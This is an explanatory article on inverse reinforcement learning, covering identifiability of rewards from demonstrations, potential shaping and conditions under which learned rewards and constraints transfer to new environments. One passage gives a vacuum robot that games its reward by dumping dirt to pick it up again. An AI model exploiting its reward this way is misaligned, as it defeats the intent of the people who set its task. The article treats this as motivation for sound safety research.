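# Inverse reinforcement learning across many environments: learning rewards and safety constraints that transfer

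## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does safety need it to carry over to new environments?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the goal down as a numerical reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm is given the behaviour, usually as recordings of a person or some other competent system (the expert), and searches for a reward that would explain it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications including helicopter aerobatics, taxi route prediction and robots that move politely among pedestrians.

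AI safety researchers took up inverse reinforcement learning because it might let a machine learn goals that nobody can write out in full. Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 1998, is the best-known advocate of this use. It works only if the learned goal remains correct outside the setting where the machine watched the expert.

### Markov decision processes, with and without limits

Almost all of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, the agent might be a household robot that carries plates from the dinner table to the kitchen. A state $s$ includes everything that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is, what it is holding, and which plates are still on the table. An action $a$ is something the robot can do, such as lifting a plate or crossing the rug. The dynamics, or transition law, $P(s'|s,a)$ give the probability that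 action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the robot crosses the rug with full hands, it usually reaches the far side of the room but occasionally falls. States, actions and dynamics together make up the environment.

A reward function $r(s,a)$ expresses a task by assigning a number to each pair of state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

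The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, used throughout the theory, is how often, discounted over time, policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The expected return is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. The reward $r$ defines the task, and the policy and the dynamics affect the return only through $\rho_\pi$. If the floor changes, the dynamics change with it, so every occupancy may change while $r$ stays the same.

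Suppose a robot gets 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 for every minute it takes, and loses 50 for a broken plate. Crossing the rug takes two minutes, and going round through the hall takes four. In the home where the robot learns, it trips on one rug crossing in a hundred and breaks a plate each time. Without discounting, the rug route is worth 10 − 2 − 0.5 = 7.5 on average and the hall route 6. In another home the floor is slippery, and the robot trips on one rug crossing in ten. The rug route is then worth only 3, so the hall route is better. The best policy differs between the two homes even though the reward function is the same.

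A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions $c_i$, each with a limit $d_i$. The agent maximises $\sum \rho_\pi r$ subject to $\sum \rho_\pi c_i \le d_i$ for every $i$. For the robot, the cost could be the number of plates broken, and the reward would then no longer include the loss of 50. Because the limit caps an average, it can still allow the robot to risk breaking a plate on some trips. With a limit of 0.05 broken plates per trip, the best policy in the slippery home crosses the rug on half of its trips, which brings the average up to the limit. A limit of zero rules out the rug in both homes.

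The loss of 50 in the unconstrained version is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward at a fixed weight. It sets no limit, so enough reward can outweigh it. If guests are waiting and each minute takes away 3 points instead of 1, the rug saves 6 points and risks 5, so a robot with the penalty now crosses the slippery floor every time, while a robot with the limit behaves as before.

### The inverse problem

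Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, started from records of an agent's behaviour over time and "in a variety of circumstances", together with its sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings and body. The problem was to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave this a precise form for a single MDP. Remove the reward, keep everything else, and add the expert's policy $\pi_E$. A solution is any reward $r$ for which

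$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

They characterised the whole set of solutions, later called the feasible reward set, and derived three algorithms. Two need the expert's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what one has in practice. The feasible set is large and always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, so they added a heuristic that chooses the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They considered only one environment, rather than the earlier "variety of circumstances".

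Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to perform nearly as well as an expert without identifying the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. For driving, the features might be whether the car has collided and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$, are the expected discounted totals of each feature, so its expected return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If a policy's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the unknown true one. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the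 largest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$, and a mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert's feature expectations to within $\epsilon$. The algorithm takes at most on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ rounds, and $\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough for it to succeed with probability $1-\delta$; neither bound grows with the number of states.

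Real experts are inconsistent, and many different mixtures of policies can match the features of imperfect behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by looking at probability distributions over whole paths. Among all distributions that match the expert's features, they picked the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond those the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

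$$P(\zeta\,|\,\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of the features along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. For uncertain outcomes the authors multiplied in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. They fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route agreed with the driver's over 79% of the distance, against 72% for a model that predicts the fastest route. All of those trips were on the same roads, so the result speaks for the model of the driver and leaves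 transfer untested.

Later theory usually states this noisy expert step by step. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an expert who maximises reward minus a charge for departing from a reference policy. If the reference is uniformly random, the charge amounts to a bonus for randomness, and the expert follows

$$\pi_E(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}.$$

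Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then continuing to act with the same noise. This expert is called entropy-regularised, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. The expert is almost optimal when $\tau$ is near zero and almost random when $\tau$ is high.

Assuming that the driver continues "in the same noisy manner" changes the predicted route choices. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same road. A model that computes $Q$ as if the driver would behave optimally from the next junction onwards predicts that half the drivers take each first road, so a quarter take each overlapping route and half take the separate one. If the model assumes noisy choices throughout, $Q$ includes the value of having two good options later, so two thirds of the drivers take the shared road and a third take each route.

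### Copying the expert or inferring the reward

A simpler way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the expert's records by supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and never infers a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no data on what to do at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that infers a reward can learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and can look for such roads in districts where it has no demonstrations.

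Cloning also has problems in the environment where the demonstrations were collected. A small error takes the learner slightly off the expert's path, where it has less data and makes a larger error, so it drifts further away. Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard remedy, DAgger, which lets the learner act, has the expert label the states it reached with the correct actions, and retrains on the enlarged data. This works while an expert is available to label the states. After the dynamics change, the old labels may be wrong because the expert would now act differently. In the slippery home, for example, a robot that copied its teacher perfectly would still cross the rug.

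One of the main reasons Arora and Doshi give for preferring a reward to a policy is that a slight change in transition noise can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. Abbeel and Ng go further and describe reinforcement learning as founded on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Their own algorithm doesn't establish this presupposition. It guarantees performance close to the expert's in the environment where the expert acted, but they state that the weights it finds need not be the true ones. Feature expectations are totals of occupancies, which depend on the dynamics, so matching the expert in one home doesn't guarantee a match in another. In the plate example, any penalty below 200 for a broken plate explains why the expert crosses the rug in the original home. A learner that settled on a penalty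 of 5 would reproduce the expert's behavior perfectly there, but it would also cross the rug in the slippery home, losing 3 points per trip under the true reward. The true reward does transfer, but whether the learned reward is close enough to it remains an open question.

### Why safety depends on transfer

One reason to learn objectives rather than write them by hand is that people write them badly. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could specify a reward for driving well. Such a reward has to use numerical weights to trade off following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed and lane changes. They remark that the true reward might be easy to state in English, as "personal happiness" for example, but an algorithm needs a function of the state. Simple rewards that look right can also fail. If a vacuum robot earns a point whenever it picks up dirt, it does best by repeatedly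 dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

A reward that works in the situations its designer considered may be wrong in others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues observe that people design a reward with particular training scenarios in mind and check that it produces the right behaviour in those, but the agent later meets scenarios that nobody considered, such as a new type of terrain. Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same weakness, because the demonstrations also cover only some situations. If a wrong reward and the right one recommend the same actions during training, no test in the training environment can tell them apart. The difference appears only after deployment, where it can do more harm than clumsy copying of the demonstrations would, because a system that plans well with a wrong reward pursues the wrong outcome competently.

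People also leave some rules unstated. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table will not add that it should not break the plates, and expects the same care when the robot lays the table or dusts the shelf above it. The state of a home can be evidence of such rules. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* uses the example of an intact vase in a room where a person, Alice, has been living. Keeping the vase intact took effort that Alice would not have made under most rewards she might have had, so its condition suggests that she values it. Dust collects on the vase without any effort, so it is not evidence of what she wants. A preference of this kind applies to the household more than to any one chore, and a robot that relearned it for each new chore would presumably break some plates while learning.

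### Two kinds of transfer

These arguments call for two different things, and the methods and theorems for them differ.

Reward transfer keeps the task and changes the dynamics. Hao and colleagues define it using two environments that share their states, actions and reward function $r$ but have different transition laws, $P_1$ and $P_2$. Their version also allows the discount factor and the temperature to change. Demonstrations come from the source environment, such as a closed test track, and the learner must find a good policy for the target environment, such as city streets. Failure is naturally measured by suboptimality, which is how much true reward the learner loses in the target environment by following the policy that is optimal for its learned reward.

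Their results show that errors can enter when a reward estimated in one environment is used to plan in another. The obvious procedure estimates the reward first and then plans in the target as though the estimate were exact, so errors in the estimate carry directly into the plan. Solving both sets of equations together removes this direct effect to first order, although sampling error in the source data still has some effect. The joint method requires source data that cover the states and actions the new policy will use. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the analysis. Both procedures, however, begin with a convention that picks one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behavior, and a poor convention would distort the results of both equally. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses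 demonstrations from several environments. It builds on earlier proofs that transfer is possible when the dynamics of those environments differ sufficiently, and it selects the dynamics so that the expert has to give fewer demonstrations.

In constraint transfer, the task changes but the rule stays the same. Each chore has its own reward function $r_1, r_2, \dots$, but all of them share a cost $c$ and its limit $d$. The learner has to infer $c$ and $d$ from demonstrations of some chores so that it can obey the constraint in a chore it has never seen performed. Inferring unknown constraints from demonstrations that respect them is called inverse constraint learning. The taxi study is an early related example. Ziebart and colleagues treated each destination as its own MDP and assumed that drivers weigh roads in the same way wherever they are going, which let them learn one set of weights from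 thousands of trips with different goals. Those weights describe preferences, though, which a driver in enough of a hurry will override, so they are not strict limits. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh also have the agent learn from many tasks, with a human who provides a demonstration whenever the agent's behaviour is surprising.

A robot that moves to a new family will usually face both changes at once, with other floors and other chores.

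### What the classical methods assume

Arora and Doshi summarise classical inverse reinforcement learning as a method that takes an optimal policy, or trajectories from one, along with prior knowledge of the states, actions and exact transition probabilities, and outputs a reward. The expert acts in a single environment, which is usually small. Ng and Russell tried their algorithms on simple test problems, and Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells for their first experiments. The Pittsburgh road map was far larger, but its dynamics were trivial, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Known dynamics are a strong assumption for a robot carrying breakable plates, because nobody has measured the chance of a fall.

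Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert is optimal, or deviates from optimal behaviour in a way the model describes exactly. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is an exception because it holds for any expert, but it only ensures that the learned policy does about as well as that expert. Methods that treat behaviour as evidence about a reward are more vulnerable to misspecification, a mismatch between how people choose and how the model assumes they choose, because it distorts the reward they infer.

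Finally, the classical problem has no constraints. A single reward function has to include everything the expert cares about, so a rule against breaking plates can only be a penalty in that function. The learner has to estimate the penalty's weight from the behavior of an expert who hardly ever breaks a plate.

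## Why can one environment not reveal the reward?

The expert in the first home would cross the rug under any penalty below 200 points for a broken plate. It would also cross if it received a bonus for every broken plate, since the bonus would give it one more reason to do so. A learner that has seen only this home needs something besides the expert's behavior to choose among these rewards.

### The feasible reward set

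Ng and Russell found a linear test for whether a reward belongs to the feasible reward set, in the case where the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it in matrix form. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ exactly when

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

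Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for an agent that follows the expert's policy. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. Multiplying it by $P_\pi$ or $P_a$ gives the expected value of the next state after the expert's action or after $a$. The condition therefore means that departing from the expert's policy for one step never leads to a next state with higher expected value. Each row is one linear inequality in the unknown rewards, like "the penalty is at most 200". If rewards also have a maximum size, the solutions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces.

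Setting $R=0$ makes the left side zero, so the all-zero reward passes the test in every environment and makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh point out that further environments cannot exclude this solution, and they do not require the learner to recognise it. They also let the learned reward differ from the true one by a positive scale factor or an added constant, because neither changes the best policy in any environment. They call these ambiguities representational. The threat to transfer comes from what they call experimental ambiguity, where two rewards both explain the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

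If rewards can depend on actions, a simple example is a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the expert would have done in that state, and 0 otherwise. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, but a robot that maximizes it will still go over the rug in the slippery home.

### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng and colleagues described a whole family of changes to a reward that leave the best policy alone. Pick any function $\phi$ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and set

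$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]-\phi(s).$$

The agent pays $\phi(s)$ when it leaves a state and collects the discounted potential of the state where it arrives. Over a run, the first step adds $\gamma\phi(s_1)-\phi(s_0)$ on average. The second step, discounted once, adds $\gamma^2\phi(s_2)-\gamma\phi(s_1)$, and the two terms in $\phi(s_1)$ cancel. After $n$ steps only $\gamma^n\phi(s_n)-\phi(s_0)$ remains, and the first part shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For every policy $\pi$, therefore,

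$$V'_\pi(s_0)=V_\pi(s_0)-\phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's return drops by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the noisy expert's $Q(s,a)$ also drops by $\phi(s)$ for every action. The differences in $Q$ between actions therefore don't change, and neither do the expert's choice probabilities.

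Occupancy measures explain why this depends on the dynamics. The discounted number of visits to a state equals the chance of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow arriving from all states, including itself. This balance holds for every policy, so the potentials that shaping adds and subtracts sum to the same total whatever the policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes the shaping terms as a space with one dimension per state, perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. Different dynamics tilt that set differently, so a shaping term built for the old dynamics is no longer perpendicular to it.

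### How much a noisy expert reveals

A perfectly optimal expert reveals which action is best but not by how much, so its feasible set is far larger than the shaping family. An entropy-regularised expert reveals more, because the relative frequencies of its actions show how much their values differ. At temperature 1, an expert who takes one action about 2.7 times as often as another values it 1 point higher.

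Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what remains unknown. Write $V(s)$ for the value of a state to the noisy expert. The formula for the expert's choices gives $\tau\log\pi_E(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Rearranging,

$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi_E(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

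The demonstrations determine the first term but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing $V$ with any other function gives a reward that still produces the policy $\pi_E$. Two feasible rewards can therefore differ only by a term of the form $v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, which is potential shaping with $\phi=-v$.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The policy's probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so it supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, which leaves $n$ numbers free. The policy still rules out the all-zero reward unless the expert acts uniformly at random, and a known temperature fixes the reward's units.

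*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar on a closely related problem in economics called dynamic discrete choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general state and action spaces, where the rewards of state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero are also undetermined.

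Setting $V=0$ everywhere gives one member of the set, the reward $\tau\log\pi_E(a|s)$, which does not depend on the dynamics. The theorem holds for every transition law, so the noisy optimum under this reward is $\pi_E$ in every environment. A learner that settles on this reward therefore does no more than behaviour cloning. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make a similar assumption, that the value function is constant, which amounts to treating the demonstrator as short-sighted.

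### An example with two actions

In state S, action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, while action R gives a reward of 0 and leads to state Y. The agent then stays in X or Y forever and receives no further reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, L has a value of 1 and R has a value of 0.

Shaping this reward with $\phi(X)=-10$ and $\phi=0$ elsewhere changes the reward for action L to $1+0.9\times(-10)=-8$ and leaves the reward for action R at 0. Each step in X gives a reward of $0.9\times(-10)+10=1$. Continued forever, these rewards are worth 10 on arrival in X, or 9 when discounted back to S. The total value of L is therefore $-8+9=1$, the same as before. If X and Y each offer only one action, an expert with temperature 1 would choose L 73% of the time under either reward.

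Then swap the destinations, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X, and leave both reward functions as they are.

| | L, original | R, original | L, swapped | R, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 0 | −8 | 9 |

L is still better under the true reward, but R scores 17 points higher than L under the shaped reward, so a noisy agent that follows the shaped reward will almost never choose L.

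The demonstrations are consistent with two reward functions. Under the true reward, the expert likes pressing L and is indifferent to X. Under the shaped reward, the expert dislikes pressing L but does it to reach X. As long as L always leads to X, the expert's behaviour can't distinguish the two. Cao and colleagues see this as the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, since observed choices reflect both the immediate reward and the value of whatever follows.

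A potential much smaller in magnitude than 10 can cause the same failure. With $\phi(X)=-c$, the swapped values are $1-0.9c$ for L and $0.9c$ for R, so the preference flips when $c$ exceeds about 0.56. Positive potentials for X do no harm here because they only strengthen the preference for L, but the learner cannot tell which kind of potential its learned reward contains.

### Redistribution among successor states

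This example changes if rewards can depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate write such rewards as $R(s,a,s')$ and define shaping as adding $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ to each transition. Shaping then leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. In the example, the penalty of 9 now applies to arriving in X, whichever action leads there. After the swap, L gives 1, while R gives −9 followed by 9 from X, so L is still the better action.

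The harm came from averaging over successor states and booking the charge to action L. That average uses the old transition probabilities. In Skalse and Abate's terms, the version with $\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]$ combines shaping with another change, successor-state redistribution. Two rewards differ by redistribution under a transition law $P$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')]\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

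In the first home of the plates example, one crossing in a hundred ends in a fall. A penalty of 50 points per fall therefore lowers the reward by an average of 0.5 per crossing. A penalty of 0.5 on every crossing, whether or not there is a fall, has the same average effect. So does giving the robot 50 points for each fall and subtracting about 1.01 for each safe crossing. Under all three rewards, the rug route is worth 7.5 and the hall 6, so an expert would behave identically under any of them. In the slippery home, where one crossing in ten ends in a fall, the rug route is worth 3 under the first reward, 7.5 under the second and about 12.1 under the third, and the third would lead a robot to seek out slippery floors.

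Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a general lemma, and Skalse and Abate built their treatment of transfer on the same idea. Let $R_1$ be the true reward, $P_1$ the training dynamics and $P_2$ the deployment dynamics. For any function $g(s,a)$, there is a reward $R_2$ that differs from $R_1$ only by redistribution under $P_1$, but has expected value exactly $g(s,a)$ under $P_2$ at every state and action where the two dynamics differ. Data that redistribution does not change, such as the policy of an optimal or entropy-regularised expert, cannot rule out $R_2$, so the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained" at those states and actions.

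To prove this, we solve two linear equations for $R_2$ at each such state and action. The average of $R_2$ under $P_1$ must equal the old average, and its average under $P_2$ must equal $g(s,a)$. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

Skalse and Abate's version measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. If the dynamics differ even slightly at a single state and action, two rewards compatible with the same behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. This holds for any behaviour. Their example is a grid that wraps around at the edges. On the slippery version, an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward gives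 1 for each of these moves. Another could give -1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. When the grid is not slippery, the first reward sends the agent right and the second sends it left.

Changing the discount factor does similar damage, even to shaping defined transition by transition. Suppose an agent receives an extra reward of 90 for entering a state and a penalty of 100 on the next step. The two cancel when $\gamma=0.9$, but when $\gamma=0.8$ the detour yields a net gain of 10.

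The lemma describes the worst case over all possible rewards, which can be extreme. A reward that matches behaviour in the first home but makes a rug crossing look worth 100 points in the slippery home would have to give about 1,105 points per fall. If the second home had falls on 1.1% of crossings instead of 10%, it would have to give nearly 100,000. A learner that limits the size of rewards therefore gets some protection against small changes between environments, although Skalse and Abate's distance does not depend on their size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar guarantee for rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, where a single expert can be enough for transfer to nearby dynamics. Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that a learner that favours simple rewards could do well if the true reward is likely to be simple.

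The lemma also relies on rewards that depend on the successor state. For rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, redistribution alone cannot change anything, and a noisy expert's behavior determines the reward up to one free number per state. The two-action example shows that these free numbers can still reverse a decision. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, exact transfer to any full range of new dynamics requires the learner to know $r(s,a)$ up to a constant.

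### Places the expert never goes

Demonstrations provide the least evidence about states that do not appear in them. If the balcony door was locked in every demonstration, the learner has no evidence about the balcony. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards on unreachable transitions can take any value. In a new home where the door is open, the learner would act on those values.

An optimal expert leaves larger gaps in what its demonstrations reveal about the reward, because it also avoids places it could reach. The reward in those places is constrained only by the requirement that going there must not look better than what the expert did. A learner can therefore assign large rewards inside such a place, as long as it also assigns a large enough penalty for entering. If the dynamics change, the agent may avoid that penalty, for instance by slipping in by accident.

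In theory, the noisy expert closes this gap because it takes every action with positive probability and so visits every state it can reach. But those probabilities can be tiny. At temperature 1, an expert picks an action that is 50 points worse than the alternative about twice in $10^{22}$ choices. Safety designers most want correct penalties for serious accidents, but no real dataset will contain an expert choosing one often enough to estimate its penalty.

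States that the agent leaves and never revisits, such as S in the two-action example, cause a subtler problem. Adding 5 points to both actions in S doesn't change what the agent does, because it collects the bonus once whichever action it takes. In a new environment with a path back to S, the same bonus would give the agent a reason to keep returning.

### Why more demonstrations do not help

Cao and colleagues note that, with longer observation, counts of how often the expert takes each action, and of where each action leads, converge to the true policy and dynamics. Even then, two rewards that produce the same policy in the same environment also produce the same distribution of demonstrations, so no estimator can distinguish them. In the two-action example, a learner that starts with even odds between the true reward and the shaped one will still have even odds after a million demonstrations,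 because each demonstration is equally probable under both. This argument assumes that the expert behaves exactly as the model specifies. A misspecified model of the expert would add further errors.

Tests in the training environment cannot reveal the ambiguity either. Skalse and Abate show that any reward compatible with a noisy expert's behavior ranks all policies correctly in that environment.

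A different kind of data can help even when more of the same kind would not. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a person compares short clips of behaviour, and errs less often when the difference in reward is larger, the comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparing a clip of a fall with a clip of a safe crossing, for example, directly reveals the penalty for a fall. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and the rewards of transitions that are impossible in training stay undetermined. A 2026 paper on choosing environments likewise finds that ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback in a single environment.

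With only one environment, the remaining option is to assume more. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one environment identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant. They find similar conditions for an expert with a deadline and a known final reward, whose behaviour changes as time runs out. But the learned reward can be wrong if such assumptions are false. In the two-action example, a learner that assumes reward depends only on the state would conclude that X gives 1/9 more reward per step than Y, which fully explains the expert's preference for L. After the swap, the learner would choose R.

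Observing an expert under different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity about the reward. Shaping terms that cancel under one transition law generally don't cancel under another, so observing the expert under both can reveal them, provided the two laws meet the rank condition in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

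## When do demonstrations from several environments determine the reward?

A reward learned from two environments has to explain the expert's behaviour in both. Demonstrations from one environment are consistent with the true reward plus any potential shaping for that environment's dynamics. Adding a second environment leaves only the rewards that are consistent with both sets of demonstrations. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when the remaining rewards still include a wrong one. Shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward, and then neither set of demonstrations can rule it out.

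The results below concern entropy-regularised experts who share one reward and whose temperature the learner knows.

### The rank condition

Every shaping term has the form $(E-\gamma P)v$, where $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. At each pair $(s,a)$, the table $Ev$ has entry $v(s)$, and the table $Pv$ has the expected value of $v(s')$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose two experts act under the dynamics $P_0$ and $P_1$, with policies $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ and value functions $V_0$ and $V_1$. The formula that Cao and colleagues derived for a single expert holds for each of them, and both versions must give the same reward:

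$$\tau\log\pi_0+(E-\gamma P_0)V_0\;=\;r\;=\;\tau\log\pi_1+(E-\gamma P_1)V_1.$$

The demonstrations give the policies and the dynamics give the matrices, which leaves one linear equation for each pair of state and action. The unknowns are the $2|\mathcal{S}|$ values of the two value functions, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Either value function then gives the reward. The equations can determine the reward at most up to a constant, because adding the same number to $V_0$ and $V_1$ in every state still satisfies them and only adds a constant to the reward.

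Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identified up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever $(E-\gamma P_0)v_0=(E-\gamma P_1)v_1$, at least one of $v_0$ and $v_1$ is constant. The definition is hard to check directly, since it covers all pairs of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent test that a computer can run, and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient:

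$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P_0,\;\;E-\gamma P_1\,\big]=2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

The matrix places the two tables side by side, and its rank is the number of independent equations for the unknown values. The test uses only the dynamics and the discount factor, so a designer can run it before collecting demonstrations. A similar test for three experts uses a larger matrix, which must have rank $3|\mathcal{S}|-1$.

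### The two-action example with a second environment

In the earlier example, L leads from S to X and R leads from S to Y, and the swapped environment exchanges the destinations. Suppose every state now offers two actions, and both actions in X lead back to X and both in Y lead back to Y. A shaped reward with potential $-c$ at X fits the expert in the original environment for any $c$. In the swapped environment, this reward makes L better than R by $1-1.8c$ points. The real expert still chooses L 73% of the time there, which at temperature 1 means a lead of 1 point, so $c$ must be zero and the second environment rules out the harmful shaping.

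The rank is still 4, while identification needs $2\times3-1=5$. The bonus for both actions in S remains unknown because neither environment has a path back to S.

If one of the two actions at X leads back to S in the second environment, the rank becomes 5 and the bonus now affects behaviour. Under the true reward, the expert at X chooses to return to S about 53% of the time. With a 5-point bonus on both actions in S, it would do so about 91% of the time.

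A second discount factor can replace the second environment. In the original environment, an expert with $\gamma=0.8$ would value L at $-8+4=-4$ under the shaped reward with $c=10$. It would choose L 2% of the time, compared with 73% under the true reward, as before. For experts who differ only in their discount factors, Rolland and colleagues give a simpler condition. When the transition table of every other action is subtracted from that of one fixed action and the differences are stacked, the resulting matrix must have rank $|\mathcal{S}|-1$. In the example the rank is 1 instead of 2, because the choice of action only matters in S, and the bonus in S again remains unknown.

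This approach depends on knowing how patient each expert is, as measured by its discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treats the discount factors as unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested gave a reward, unique up to a constant, that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a reward that is unique for the assumed discount factors can still be wrong.

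### Transfer without full identification

Environments with random dynamics pass the rank test easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them reached the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid, one where the agent's moves were random 20% of the time and one where they were random 40% of the time, also reached the required rank, which was 199.

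Demonstrations from more realistic environments often fail to determine the reward because these environments include something the agent can't influence, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market. Suppose a delivery robot's reward includes 5 extra points on every rainy day. The robot gets these points whatever it does, so its behaviour never reveals them. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then remains ambiguous with any number of experts, even if some work in rainier places than others. Here, the ambiguity is harmless unless the robot gains some control over the rain.

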